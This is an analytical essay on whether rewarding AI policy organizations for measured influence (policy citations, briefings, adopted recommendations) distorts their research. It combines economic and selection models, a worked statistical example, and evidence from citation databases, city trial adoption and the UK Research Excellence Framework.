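Advisers may also exaggerate their findings instead of softening them. *On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022) models an adviser whose client pays her to do research. She has a reason to exaggerate her findings when the project is expensive and to play them down when it is cheap. She misreports the size of the effect but not its direction. The client does best by ignoring extreme recommendations on expensive projects and mild ones on cheap projects. If AI policy works like this, a group that studies a costly licensing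 system might overstate its benefits, which is the reverse of what critics of measured influence usually expect.

### Honest organizations and selective funding

Funding can also shift the balance of published research even when every researcher is honest and ignores the incentives. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat but differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false results. In the simulation, more effort means fewer mistakes but also fewer studies, and journals publish new findings only when they are positive.

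At each step of the simulation, the computer draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten and picks the one that has earned the most from its publications. A new laboratory opens and copies that one's methods, with occasional small random changes. Careless laboratories publish more, so later laboratories are more likely to copy them, and average effort falls even though nobody in the model decides to cut corners.

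In the model, the pressure to reduce effort is strong because a laboratory at the lowest level of effort publishes almost nine times as much as one at the starting level. One in ten new hypotheses is true, and a laboratory detects 80% of the true ones. At the starting level, it also gets a positive result for 5% of the false ones, so about 36% of its positive findings are wrong. At the lowest level, about 88% are wrong.

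Replication did not solve the problem in Smaldino and McElreath's simulations. Half of all studies were attempts to replicate earlier ones, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from that finding. Effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and others copied them because they were the most productive of all.

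They also looked for signs of this in real science. Statistical power is a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists, and methodologists have been asking for higher power since the 1960s. In 44 reviews of the social and behavioral sciences covering 1960 to 2011, the average power to detect a small effect was only 24% and hadn't improved. Smaldino and McElreath call this evidence persuasive but not conclusive, since scientists could also have been cutting corners deliberately.

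For selection to work over many generations, organizations have to differ, the differences have to affect which ones survive, and new organizations have to inherit the survivors' habits. All of this is plausible for AI policy. Some groups naturally favor incremental proposals, funders may find those groups' records easier to defend, and their fellows and former staff go on to start other groups. But the simulations ran for a million steps, or about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes. Most AI policy organizations have been through only a few rounds of funding, so inheritance seems unlikely to have had much effect yet.

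Even a single round of funding can have a selection effect. Manheim gives the example of a college that admits students with high grades. The college may end up with more people who chose easy classes, even if no student reacts to the policy. Similarly, a funder that renews the most influential third of its grantees may get a more agreeable set of organizations, even if none of them changes what it says. Interviews about whether researchers feel pressure would not reveal this. Detecting it would require comparing the groups that closed with the groups that survived.

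The simulated decline also depends on careful work having no advantage except accuracy. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) modeled laboratories that could use effort to choose better hypotheses as well as to test them. The lowest-effort outcome remained possible, but there was now also a stable outcome with high effort and few false findings, and in many versions of the model laboratories were more likely to reach it. Careless laboratories no longer published more than careful ones, because they wasted time on hypotheses that were probably false. Giving every laboratory good hypotheses didn't have this effect, because finding them then took no effort.

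Whether selecting groups for influence harms AI policy research may depend on whether careful analysis helps a group find proposals that officials will adopt. Careful analysis probably helps when a careless proposal would fail for obvious legal or technical reasons, but probably doesn't when officials mainly want support for a decision they have already made.

### Keeping quiet and choosing the question

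An adviser may hold back the truth even from a decision-maker who wants exactly the same things. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), the decision-maker worries that the adviser might be biased toward one option, and the adviser doesn't want to look biased.

Suppose an official suspects that some AI policy groups want strict regulation whatever the evidence. A group without this bias finds that a new kind of model does need strict controls. If it recommends them, it will look like one of the biased groups, and the official may discount its advice next year. Recommending lighter controls would protect the group's reputation but lead to a worse decision this year. A group that cares enough about its reputation will recommend lighter controls whatever it finds, and the official will then learn nothing from the advice. When Morris repeats the game, the adviser cares about her reputation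 only because she wants her later advice to count, so her wish to be useful later makes her current advice uninformative.

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes a related problem that is closer to rewarding adopted recommendations. An adviser knows more than the decision-maker about several possible projects. They agree about which projects are better, but the decision-maker can also reject them all, and the adviser values that option less than the decision-maker does. The adviser therefore tends to recommend whichever project looks better to the decision-maker, even when a different one would be better for both.

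For example, a think tank might know that licensing AI developers would do more good than a disclosure rule, but recommend the disclosure rule because it expects the official to do nothing if it proposes licensing. This kind of pandering occurs when doing nothing is moderately attractive to the official. Che and colleagues also find that it persists under the best decision rule the official could commit to, if she can't pay for good advice. A funder who rewards adoption probably makes the pandering worse, because the think tank would lose even more if the official did nothing. The Center for AI Policy's decision not to ask Congress for a pause might fit this model. But asking for less can also be good judgment if a rejected proposal would achieve nothing.

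In all these models the research question is fixed, but in practice a policy group chooses its questions and can often guess which ones would have unwelcome answers. It might study how to improve companies' voluntary safety commitments but never study whether those commitments work, and everything it publishes could still be accurate. This may be the hardest distortion to detect, because critics can only check the reports a group publishes.

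Researchers may avoid unwelcome evidence even when money isn't the motive. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who find it unpleasant to think about a bad future and can choose to ignore evidence of it. This avoidance spreads when it harms others. If my colleagues ignore a danger, my prospects get worse, so the truth becomes more painful to face and I am more likely to ignore it too. Denial that made me better off would not spread this way. In a hierarchy, realism and denial both tend to spread downward from the leaders. A group whose strategy depends entirely on access to one ministry might avoid asking whether that access has ever achieved anything, and its junior staff might learn not to raise the subject.

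### How this fits the variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy can stop tracking a goal.

*Regressional* failure happens whenever a proxy is imperfect. If a score equals true quality plus random noise, the highest scorers tend to be lucky as well as good, so they'll be worse than their scores suggest. No measure avoids this completely, but it is fairly harmless when the noise is random, because the top scorers are still better than average.

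*Extremal* failure happens when the proxy works in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, having a few citations in policy documents might distinguish careful groups from careless ones, but the group with the most citations might just be a ministry's favorite supplier.

*Causal* failure happens when acting on a proxy changes what it indicates. Suppose officials mostly invite competent groups to brief them. If a funder notices this and pays every grantee to arrange more briefings, the number of briefings will rise, but it will no longer indicate competence.

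*Adversarial* failure involves other people with goals of their own. The "cobra effect" is named after a supposed example from colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a less direct version, in which someone who knows what a decision-maker will reward exploits it in advance. If an AI company knew that philanthropies favored influential groups, it could help groups with lab-friendly proposals become influential. The philanthropies might then support the company's preferred proposals without realizing it.

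Selection among honest organizations is a regressional failure, and becomes extremal if the most influential groups are unlike the rest. Diverted effort, conformity and self-censorship are all versions of the cobra effect, because in each case the reward changes what researchers are trying to do. Putting them in one category hides many differences between them. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post responding to an earlier version of the scheme, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. Both criticisms seem fair, but the scheme does separate failures that need somebody to respond to the reward from those that don't.

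### A worked example

A simple example shows when funding research based on its influence helps and when it harms. The quantities in the example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI policy.

Suppose each organization has one proposal. The proposal has a value *V*, meaning how much good it would do if adopted, and a palatability *P*. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them, *r*, is positive if better proposals tend to be more palatable and negative if they tend to be less so. The funder can't observe *V*. It sees an influence score in which palatability counts for twice as much as value:

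*S* = 0.5*V* + *P*

The funder supports the top 10% of organizations by this score. If it could see *V* and support the top 10% by value, the average *V* of its grantees would be about 1.76, because the top tenth of any bell curve averages about 1.76 standard deviations above the mean. If it chose at random, the average would be 0.

With the influence score, the result depends on how closely *S* tracks *V*. The covariance of the two is 0.5 + *r*: the 0.5 comes from the value term in the score, and the *r* from the connection between value and palatability. The variance of *S* is 0.25 + 1 + *r*, or 1.25 + *r*. The average value of the funded proposals is therefore:

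1.76 × (0.5 + *r*) / √(1.25 + *r*)

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on 0.5 + *r*. Choosing by influence is therefore better than choosing at random when *r* is above -0.5, and worse when it is below. When value and palatability are unrelated (*r* = 0), the average is 0.79, a bit less than half of what a funder who could see *V* would get. At *r* = -0.7, the average is -0.47.

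So far no organization has reacted to the score. Now suppose organizations try to make their proposals palatable, and some succeed much more than others, so that the spread of *P* doubles. The proposals themselves are no worse than before, but palatability now accounts for more of the differences in score, and the average value at *r* = 0 falls from 0.79 to 0.43.

| Correlation *r* | Average *V*, original spread of *P* | Average *V*, doubled spread of *P* |
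|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| -0.3 | 0.36 | -0.09 |
| -0.5 | 0 | -0.49 |
| -0.7 | -0.47 | -0.94 |

With the doubled spread, the sign depends on 0.5 + 2*r*, so the score becomes harmful once *r* is below -0.25. At *r* = -0.3, the score goes from helping the funder to hurting it slightly. The table also assumes that work on palatability takes nothing away from the analysis. If it lowered the value of every proposal by 0.2, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests it might, every figure in the right-hand column would fall by 0.2.

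Being more selective makes a good score more useful and a bad one more harmful, so crowded funding rounds should increase both effects. If the funder supported only the top 1%, the average at the original spread would rise to 1.19 when *r* = 0 and fall to -0.72 when *r* = -0.7.

In this example, greater selectivity never turns a helpful score into a harmful one, but that is a special feature of bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Both are more likely when very large gaps are fairly common. Such gaps could easily arise with influence, since one well-connected group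 may have many times the access of a typical one for reasons unrelated to its research.

The crucial unknown is *r*, the correlation between a proposal's value and its palatability. It might be positive, because officials often dislike proposals that are vague, illegal or impossible to enforce, and those proposals would do little good. It might be negative for the most serious risks, if the measures that would help most are also expensive for companies and awkward for governments. We can't infer the sign of *r* from the fact that value and palatability both raise influence. Manheim makes the same point with basketball, where height and coordination both help a player but taller people tend to be less coordinated.

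The proposals that funders see may also have a lower *r* than all possible proposals, because people seldom write up ideas that are both useless and unpopular. Without those ideas, a larger share of the unpopular proposals will be good.

### When the distortion should be small

Researchers who care about getting the answer right are the most obvious protection. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage depends on people doing some good work without a reward for it, and most AI policy researchers could probably earn more elsewhere. But people who care about the outcome may still not be candid. Morris's adviser misreports because she cares about future decisions, and the adviser in *Pandering to Persuade* wants the best project she can get the decision-maker to accept. A researcher who is very worried about an AI catastrophe might be more willing than others to soften a report to keep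 access to policymakers.

Personal motivation also doesn't stop selection. Smaldino and McElreath model laboratories that are all honest, and the research still gets worse. They think much real science stays good partly because scientists' careers also depend on the quality of their work and the esteem of their peers. The AI funders who look at strategic judgment as well as track record may provide a similar safeguard, if they can recognize good work.

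Officials who reward accuracy would help with both problems. In the worked example, this means giving *V* more weight in the score. If value counted as much as palatability, the score would be better than a lottery at any correlation above -1. Even at *r* = -0.7, the funded proposals would have an average value of 0.68 instead of -0.47, without the funder doing anything. But officials can reward accuracy only if they can recognize it, through their own expertise or because events show who was right.

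Rewarding influence should therefore distort research least on questions such as what a data center will cost or whether a reporting rule is enforceable, because bad advice on these soon becomes embarrassing and better proposals are usually easier to adopt. It should distort research most on rare disasters that would be expensive to prevent, where valuable advice is more likely to be unwelcome and a mistake that policymakers like may never be discovered.

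## What do citations, briefings and adopted recommendations actually record?

The worked example assumed that palatability affects an organization's influence twice as much as value does. Researchers in other fields have found some evidence on the real weights by studying which papers policymakers cite and which tested ideas governments adopt. Their results suggest that citations and adoptions partly reflect quality, though less than a funder might hope. An organization can also increase its citations, briefings or adopted recommendations without improving its analysis.

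### How a policy citation enters the count

Many large studies of policy citations use Overton, a commercial database. It collects public documents from the websites of more than 30,000 sources, including governments, international bodies, think tanks and charities. It extracts the references in each document and links them to scholarly works through the DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers attach to journal articles. Szomszor and Adie (2022) analyzed a version with 4.5 million documents, which together cited about 3.6 million different works.

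Overton's definition of a policy document includes think tank reports as well as legal documents, clinical guidelines and parliamentary transcripts. An AI policy organization can therefore receive a policy citation from another think tank even if no official has heard of the organization.

About 88% of the files in the database contain no reference to a scholarly work, while 4.4% supply 89% of all such references. A research group whose subject comes up in these heavily footnoted files is much more likely to have a high citation count than one whose subject is handled in short ministry notes. Of the works from 2010–14 with any policy citations, 58% had exactly one, so a single extra footnote could double their count.

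Overton can't record phone calls, confidential memos or cases where an official uses an idea without citing it. The one-page memos that Moss writes for individual officials would not appear in it. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, point out that matching by DOI also leaves out every publication that lacks one. Many of the reports that AI policy groups post on their own websites probably lack one. Overton does track references from one policy document to another, so it can still record citations of such a report if it already collects that group's publications.

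How often policy documents cite a paper depends a good deal on its subject and age. Fang and colleagues found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of 18 million papers published between 2010 and 2019. The share was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities, 0.9% in mathematics and computer science, and about 0.4% for papers in conference proceedings, where much AI research appears. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 6.5% of the papers from 2010 and 0.8% of those from 2019. A funder who compared two grantees after two years might see almost no citations for either. Over a longer period, the funder might favor a grantee that writes about social policy over one that tests AI models, regardless of the quality of their work.

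### Do citations match other signs of influence?

British research councils ask grant holders to declare what came of their grants, including any influence on policy. Szomszor and Adie used these declarations as a separate check on Overton. For each of 67,702 projects that began between 2014 and 2020, they counted the policy outcomes that the researchers had declared and the Overton citations to the project's publications. The correlation was 0.42, and it fell to 0.32 when they counted only declared outcomes that were themselves citations in policy documents, guidelines or reviews.

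| Research council | Projects declaring any policy outcome | Correlation, all outcomes | Correlation, citations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 7% | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Arts and Humanities | 14% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Biotechnology and Biological Sciences | 8% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Engineering and Physical Sciences | 5% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Economic and Social | 17% | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Medical | 16% | 0.63 | 0.20 |
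| Natural Environment | 14% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.42 means that one count explains about 18% of the variation in the other. Even this may overstate how well the database tracks policy influence. Large grants produce more papers and more outcomes of every kind, so the two counts would rise together somewhat even if citations had nothing to do with policy influence. A few extreme projects can also create a high correlation when most projects score zero, which might be why the correlation was 0.98 in mechanical engineering and 0.58 in politics and international studies, where one would expect citations to mean more. Overton's owner paid for the research, and Adie works for the company.

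The declared outcomes are also a rough yardstick, because they depend on what researchers remember and choose to report. Overton may pick up real influence that they left out. But both sources measure influence, so even a perfect correlation between them would not have been evidence that the research was right. Szomszor and Adie also compared citations with reviewers' scores for universities' impact in the British research assessment, and found a correlation in some disciplines but no clear one in many others.

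### What policymakers cite

Studies of which papers attract policy citations give better evidence on quality. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (Dorta-González, 2025) examined 149,557 articles from journals that political scientists had rated, using data from Altmetric, another service that tracks mentions of research. The average article had 0.21 policy citations. The best predictor of policy citations was the number of citations from other scholars. With the other factors held constant and both counts on a logarithmic scale, an article one standard deviation above the average in scholarly citations had about a quarter of a standard deviation more policy citations.

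This is mildly encouraging if scholars tend to cite sound work. Dorta-González suggests that policymakers regard highly cited research as more trustworthy. But scholars and officials may just be interested in the same topics, and the whole model explained only about 16% of the variation. Experts' ratings of the journals are arguably a more direct judgment of quality. Articles in better-rated journals got more policy citations in a simpler comparison, but the relationship became very slightly negative once the model included scholarly citations and the other factors.

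News coverage, blog posts and some kinds of open access were also associated with more policy citations, though these associations were about a fifth to a quarter as large as the one for scholarly citations. Mentions on X were associated with slightly fewer. A group could therefore try to raise its count without changing its articles, by hiring a press officer and paying journals to make them free to read. The correlations don't prove that this would work, and free access might help officials find good research.

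Mokarrama and Alhoori (2025), in *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents*, tested whether policy documents cite relevant research. They used language models to compare the text of about 2,300 articles on children and young people with the text of the US policy documents that cited them, and concluded that the research was mostly relevant. It's hard to know how much weight to put on this, because average similarity depended heavily on the model, and they did not compare the articles with randomly chosen policy documents, which might also have looked quite similar. A high score also shows only that two texts discuss similar things. The cited research could still be wrong, or officials could have misread it.

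Mokarrama and Alhoori also describe an earlier analysis of injury compensation policy in Victoria, Australia, which found that every reference was used to support the policy. They list three uses of research that other scholars have identified: directly informing a decision, slowly changing how people think about a problem, and lending authority to a position that someone already holds. A citation counts the same whichever use it reflects.

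### Where US government bodies get their research

For AI policy organizations, citations to think tanks matter more than citations to journal articles. In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) used Overton to study about 2 million US policy documents published between 1998 and 2021 by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organizations. They looked at the policy documents that government bodies cited and called a document "science-based" if it cited at least one scientific publication.

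Most of the non-science-based documents that government bodies cited came from other parts of government. Think tanks were the most common source of the science-based ones, supplying close to 58% of those cited by Congress. Think tanks therefore seem to be one of the main routes by which research reaches American officials, and a citation to one can't be assumed to be merely decorative. But the label "science-based" doesn't guarantee much, since a document needs only a single reference to qualify.

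Party control partly determines which think tanks Congress cites. Kim and colleagues estimated its effect using tens of thousands of committee documents, adjusting for subject and trends over time. Their coefficients imply that under a Democratic majority, a House committee document had about 50% higher odds of citing a left-leaning think tank and about 20% lower odds of citing a right-leaning one. In the Senate, Democratic control raised the odds for left-leaning think tanks by almost 40% but had no clear effect for right-leaning ones.

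This is probably the best evidence that citations depend on how palatable research is to the people in power, since a think tank's research doesn't improve when its allies win an election. Committees with new majorities may take up different questions, which the controls for subject would only partly capture, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Think tanks without an ideological lean saw no significant change in either chamber. A nonpartisan AI policy group might therefore avoid this bias, though it could still gain or lose citations depending on how well its proposals suit the people in power.

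Quality may play some part too. Think tanks that cite scientific papers in more of their publications receive more citations from other think tanks, whether they are on the left, right or center. Documents that cite more science also get more policy citations. But these are associations, and a report can cite research without using it well. If funders began to reward such citations, a group could quickly add footnotes to its reports.

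Citations between think tanks are especially easy to inflate. More than half of those that Kim and colleagues examined were between groups in the same ideological camp. Several friendly groups could cite one another's reports without dishonesty, and the total would look to a funder like growing policy influence. Excluding citations from think tanks would help, but groups could still submit their own work to government consultations and hope that it appears in the published list of evidence.

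### Ten testimonies and one phone call

No database tracks briefings the way Overton tracks citations in policy documents, so funders mostly depend on what organizations report. An hour with the official drafting a rule and ten minutes with an intern both count as one meeting, so a funder can learn little from the total without knowing who attended and what they did afterwards.

Moss argues that testifying to a congressional subcommittee ten times might have far less influence than a single White House request for a five-minute call. The testimonies would look better in an annual report, because they are public and anybody can count them. The call might be confidential, and the think tank might not learn for months whether it had affected anything.

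Funders could give more weight to briefings that officials request than to meetings that an organization arranges. Moss counts the requested briefings as influence and the arranged meetings as outputs. But an official may request a briefing because the adviser is competent, is nearby and answers quickly, or will say what the official wants to hear.

One AI safety grantmaker worried that advocacy groups scored on congressional meetings would schedule hundreds of low-quality ones with less relevant staff. A group that briefs 50 staff members who work on AI legislation could easily triple its total by visiting 100 more whose offices have no role in that legislation, and its influence would hardly change. It could also record a meeting with three people as three briefings, or ask a friendly staff member to send a formal request for a meeting that was going to happen anyway. These tactics take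 time, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that some of it will come out of research.

Contact with legislators can still make a difference. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a program that connects researchers with congressional offices. In a pilot, organizers matched researchers with ten offices, which made 79 requests for evidence about children and young people, including requests for briefs, speakers and policy analysis. A later randomized trial found that the program affected the use of research in legislation. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a tally of meetings, because it shows what would have happened without the contact.

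The trial measured whether legislators used research, not whether their laws improved. A program that responds to requests also lets legislators choose many of the questions. It may work well for an office that wants to know how to improve a school program but do little for someone with evidence the office would rather not hear.

### Which tested ideas cities adopted

An adopted recommendation looks like a more demanding measure, because somebody with authority has to act. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied how often adoption happens when the evidence is unusually good. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomized trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organization that uses psychology to improve public services. Most tested a cheap letter or online message meant to get people to do something, such as pay an overdue traffic fine.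 Some revised messages the city already sent, but most were new. From 2021, the researchers contacted every city department involved and asked whether it had later used a tested version.

The cities adopted only 27% of these ideas, even though adoption should have been easy. The ideas were cheap, the cities had helped to design them, and legal and political objections had generally been dealt with before the trials started. City staff also received a short, non-technical report of the results.

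The strength of the evidence made little difference. DellaVigna and colleagues also asked 118 researchers and practitioners to predict the results, and most of their predictions were far off.

| Type of trial | Experts' average prediction of adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 11% | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 23% | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 47% | 30% |
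| New communication | 30% | 12% |
| Change to an existing communication | 41% | 67% |

By far the best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending a similar communication. Cities adopted 14 of the 21 ideas that changed an existing communication, but only 6 of the 52 that required a new one. The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city and when they looked only at online messages, which cost almost nothing to send.

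DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is organizational inertia. If a department already mails a notice every month, somebody only has to change the wording. If the notice was created for the trial, somebody has to decide to send it again, find the staff and make it part of the routine. Whenever cities failed to adopt a new communication, they stopped sending anything rather than choosing a different version. City employees said that making adoption a priority for decision-makers would help most, and ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

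Evidence could still matter a lot to adoption, but the study was too small to confirm it. Cities adopted 38% of the ideas in the top third by size of effect, compared with 17% in the bottom third. This difference was not statistically significant, but each group contained only about 24 trials, and a rough calculation puts the true difference between slightly below zero and about 45 percentage points. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalyzed data from an experiment in Brazil, in which mayors who learned that a taxpayer reminder letter had worked were more likely to adopt it. The information seemed to have more effect in cities that were already sending a letter.

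The difference between new and existing communications could mislead a funder who counts adoptions. Suppose two groups each make ten equally good recommendations, one for changes to existing procedures and the other for new procedures. At the rates in these cities, the first group would have about seven recommendations adopted and the second about one. The funder would conclude that the first group was far better at its job, and the second would learn to make smaller proposals.

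AI policy probably offers similar choices. Adding a question about AI to a form that companies already file is easier than creating a new reporting system, and both are easier than setting up a regulator. Adoption of the smaller change would be poor evidence that it was the better idea, though it may well be, particularly if the existing form reaches the right companies. The comparison with city letters is limited, because governments sometimes create new institutions when ministers care enough about a problem, and inertia may then matter less than politics.

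Groups can raise their adoption numbers without changing any policy. They can recommend something that a ministry has already decided to do, divide one proposal into five recommendations, or word a proposal so loosely that almost any later law appears to adopt it. A funder would have to decide whether to count edits to draft bills that never pass, such as the three that the Center for AI Policy helped edit. Counting only enacted laws would prevent some exaggeration, but it would make ambitious proposals look even less successful.

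### Quality, palatability and habit

Influence appears to follow both quality and palatability. Work that scholars cite more, or that draws on science, also tends to get more policy citations, but neither directly tests whether the work is sound. Committees' citations change when party control of a chamber changes, which is harder to explain without palatability. Routine seems to matter too, because the cities ignored effective ideas that nobody seems to have opposed.

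These studies don't settle whether good proposals tend to be palatable, which determined whether rewarding influence helped or harmed in the earlier model. The city trials offer weak evidence that many aren't. Adopting every effective idea would have raised the outcomes the cities were trying to improve by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The actual gain was about 0.9 points, and almost all of the shortfall came from ideas that needed a new communication. Much of the value was therefore in proposals that fitted badly with existing practice. That is partly because there were more than twice as many of these proposals as others, so the result doesn't show that they were better on average.

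None of these studies measured whether advice about AI policy was correct. DellaVigna and colleagues could compare adoption with effectiveness because every idea had gone through a randomized trial first. A think tank that recommends licensing AI developers has no such trial, and if a government takes its advice, adoption may be the only result anyone can observe for years.

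## Has paying for impact changed research in universities and government contracts?

For more than a decade, British universities have received some of their public funding for the influence of their research outside academia. This has clearly changed how academics describe their work, but there is much less evidence that it has changed their findings. Research done under government contract offers better evidence of how funders affect findings. The client seems to affect a study's conclusions mainly by choosing its question, which can happen whether or not anyone measures influence.

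### How British universities earn money for impact

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is the UK's national assessment of university research, and earlier versions date back to 1986. The country's four higher education funding bodies run it and use the results to help divide about £2 billion a year. Three REF staff members acknowledge in *REF 2029 Town Hall* that this link to money "inevitably drives behaviour" (Corradi, Emmett and Piotrowski, 2026).

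The funding bodies added impact to the assessment in the 2014 round. They define it as an effect, change or benefit outside academia, for example to the economy, public policy or health. Each department submits short case studies that describe the research, explain what changed because of it, and list outside sources that can confirm the change. Panels that include people from outside universities grade the case studies from 4* down to unclassified, based on *reach* (how many people benefited and how varied they were) and *significance* (how much better off those people were).

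Impact counted for 20% of the total score in 2014 and 25% in 2021, according to *Governing by narratives* (Bandola-Gill and Smith, 2021). Imperial College London's *Engagement and Impact* gives the same 25% for the next round, REF 2029. If the whole £2 billion followed that weight, impact would be worth about £500 million a year. In England, the main funding formula pays only for work graded 3* or 4*, and gives 4* four times the weight of 3*. A department therefore gains far more from improving a case study from good to outstanding than from poor to fair.

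The number of case studies depends on the department's size. Under REF 2029's (2025) rules, a department with nine full-time researchers may submit just one, which then decides a quarter of its result. A department with 30 submits three, so each is worth about 8%. The department picks its strongest examples, which don't have to represent its work as a whole. Three influential people could therefore earn the impact score for all 30, and the other 27 could in principle ignore impact. A small think tank that depends on grants can't protect most of its researchers in this way.

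Under the rules, a case study qualifies only if the change would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without the department's research. But the new round no longer requires that research to reach at least 2* for quality. The funding bodies considered this threshold burdensome and thought it excluded valuable local research. A department can now earn impact money from work that would once have been too weak to qualify, although panels still grade its research separately. The organizers of REF 2029 have since finalized all the guidance.

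### Bigger promises and tidier stories

British research councils used to ask grant applicants for a "pathway to impact", a statement predicting how the proposed research would benefit society. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2017) interviewed 50 academics in Britain and Australia about these statements. The academics commonly saw exaggeration as unavoidable when research had no obvious use, as in theoretical physics or literary theory. The same researchers' summary in The Conversation, *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, quotes a British professor on overclaiming: "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes."

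The interviews covered only two universities, so they can't show how common this was. They also concern exaggerated forecasts rather than findings, and a physicist who promises better batteries may run the same experiment as one who promises nothing. The exaggeration could still send money to the wrong projects, though some of the interviewees had reviewed such statements and presumably knew not to take them literally.

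REF case studies describe past influence, so academics have less freedom to invent, but they still have to make a neat story out of events that were often messy. Bandola-Gill and Smith interviewed or held focus groups with 24 people at one research-intensive university. One of them, a physicist, described magnetoresistance, an effect that a researcher discovered by accident while funded by a company. The company had no interest in patenting it, but about ten years later the effect made much larger hard drives possible. That kind of history is hard to fit into a case study that has to show a clear line from a paper to a benefit.

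Bandola-Gill and Smith also read 66 case studies from the 2014 round, drawn from the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring universities in each of public health, sociology and history. Almost any kind of impact was eligible, but they found only four basic plots.

| Plot | High-scoring universities | Low-scoring universities | Share from high-scoring universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research solved a problem | 23 | 8 | 74% |
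| Research produced a tool for decision-makers | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Research changed how people understood a problem | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| Research engaged the public | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| All | 42 | 24 | 64% |

About 90% of the case studies from high-scoring universities used numbers as evidence of their effects, compared with 54% of the others. Numbers may impress panels, or larger benefits may be easier to count. Fast Track Impact's *Using narratives for research impact assessment is less problematic*, a post defending the case studies, argues that panels are supposed to reward differences in content, and that only an effect of language on scores would support the critics. This distinction is sound, but Fast Track Impact trains academics in producing impact and so has an interest in the system.

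Universities' choice of which case studies to submit seems more worrying than how they write them. Participants told Bandola-Gill and Smith that universities most often excluded case studies about changing how people understand a problem, because they seemed risky. Yet five of the eight case studies of this kind in the sample came from high-scoring universities, almost exactly the same proportion as in the sample overall. Eight is a very small number, and the universities had presumably submitted only their best. But if their caution was mistaken, they were discouraging this work more than the panels were. AI policy organizations could likewise be too cautious with funders who invite criticism of current policy proposals.

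None of this shows that academics changed their research to suit the assessment. The funding bodies announced the impact criterion only in 2009, when much of the research behind the 2014 case studies was probably already finished or well under way. Later rounds would be a better test, especially if somebody compared the questions similar departments studied before and after the change.

### What researchers leave out for officials

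Evidence that the content of research changed comes from an earlier period. In 2006 and 2007, the social scientist Katherine Smith interviewed people who worked on health inequalities in England and Scotland. *Fools, Facilitators and Flexians* (Smith 2012) focuses on the 32 who had worked as academics. Nearly all of them felt they had to sell their ideas to research funders. One joked that if somebody offered money for research on cycling, they would all take up the sociology of cycling.

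More than half of the academics wanted to challenge the government's whole approach to health inequalities. Several of them said they made their message deliberately vague when they addressed policymakers. One, who also advised the government, set aside their belief that public health needed major changes and talked about "more practical things". Another, who had worked for an organization funded by a government department, described an unwritten understanding that they wouldn't cause trouble. This academic called the censorship "self-imposed" and said they spoke much more pointedly at academic events.

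In at least one case, the research papers were vague too. An academic thought that nothing could protect people from severe poverty, but knew policymakers would not like to hear it. The academic's team published papers that did not claim to be sure what caused ill health. Some of that doubt may have been justified, but the academic attributed it to the audience rather than the data.

Nobody told Smith that they had promoted ideas their research didn't support. The researchers left things out or said them less clearly. That can still mislead an official who hears several experts recommend modest measures and doesn't know that they privately think those measures will fail. The adviser in *Pandering to Persuade* similarly recommends what the decision-maker is likely to accept.

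There are also signs of a selection effect. About a quarter of the academics wanted to work closely with policymakers, and all of them had done so. Of those who wanted to challenge policy, only five felt they had made room for it. Three of the five had retired or were about to, and the other two were unusually successful researchers with strong quantitative skills. One of those two sometimes overstated how long a project would take and used the spare time for critical work that was harder to fund. Several of the dissatisfied critics were thinking of leaving British academia. In *Research, policy and funding* (2010), which drew on the same interviews, Smith had argued that the demand for policy-relevant research was leaving less and less room for new ideas.

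These interviews took place before the REF existed, so its impact scores can't have caused what Smith found. The pressure came from competition for grants, a belief that funders wanted policy relevance, and a wish to stay credible with government. AI policy organizations face all three. But Smith had no comparison group of academics with secure funding, so it is hard to tell how much of the self-censorship was due to money. People who badly want to reduce health inequalities might soften their message to get policymakers to listen, even if nobody paid them to.

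### Research that stops a policy

Rewarding influence may also undervalue research that persuades a government to do nothing. Brookings' *(re)Searching for impact*, a commentary by a researcher who studies poverty, gives the example of a policymaker who has one piece of evidence for building roads. She commissions more research, which suggests that railways would be better. Accumulating evidence like this should improve policy in the long run, but for now it makes her plan harder to push through, and a funder looking for impact would see only that nothing was built.

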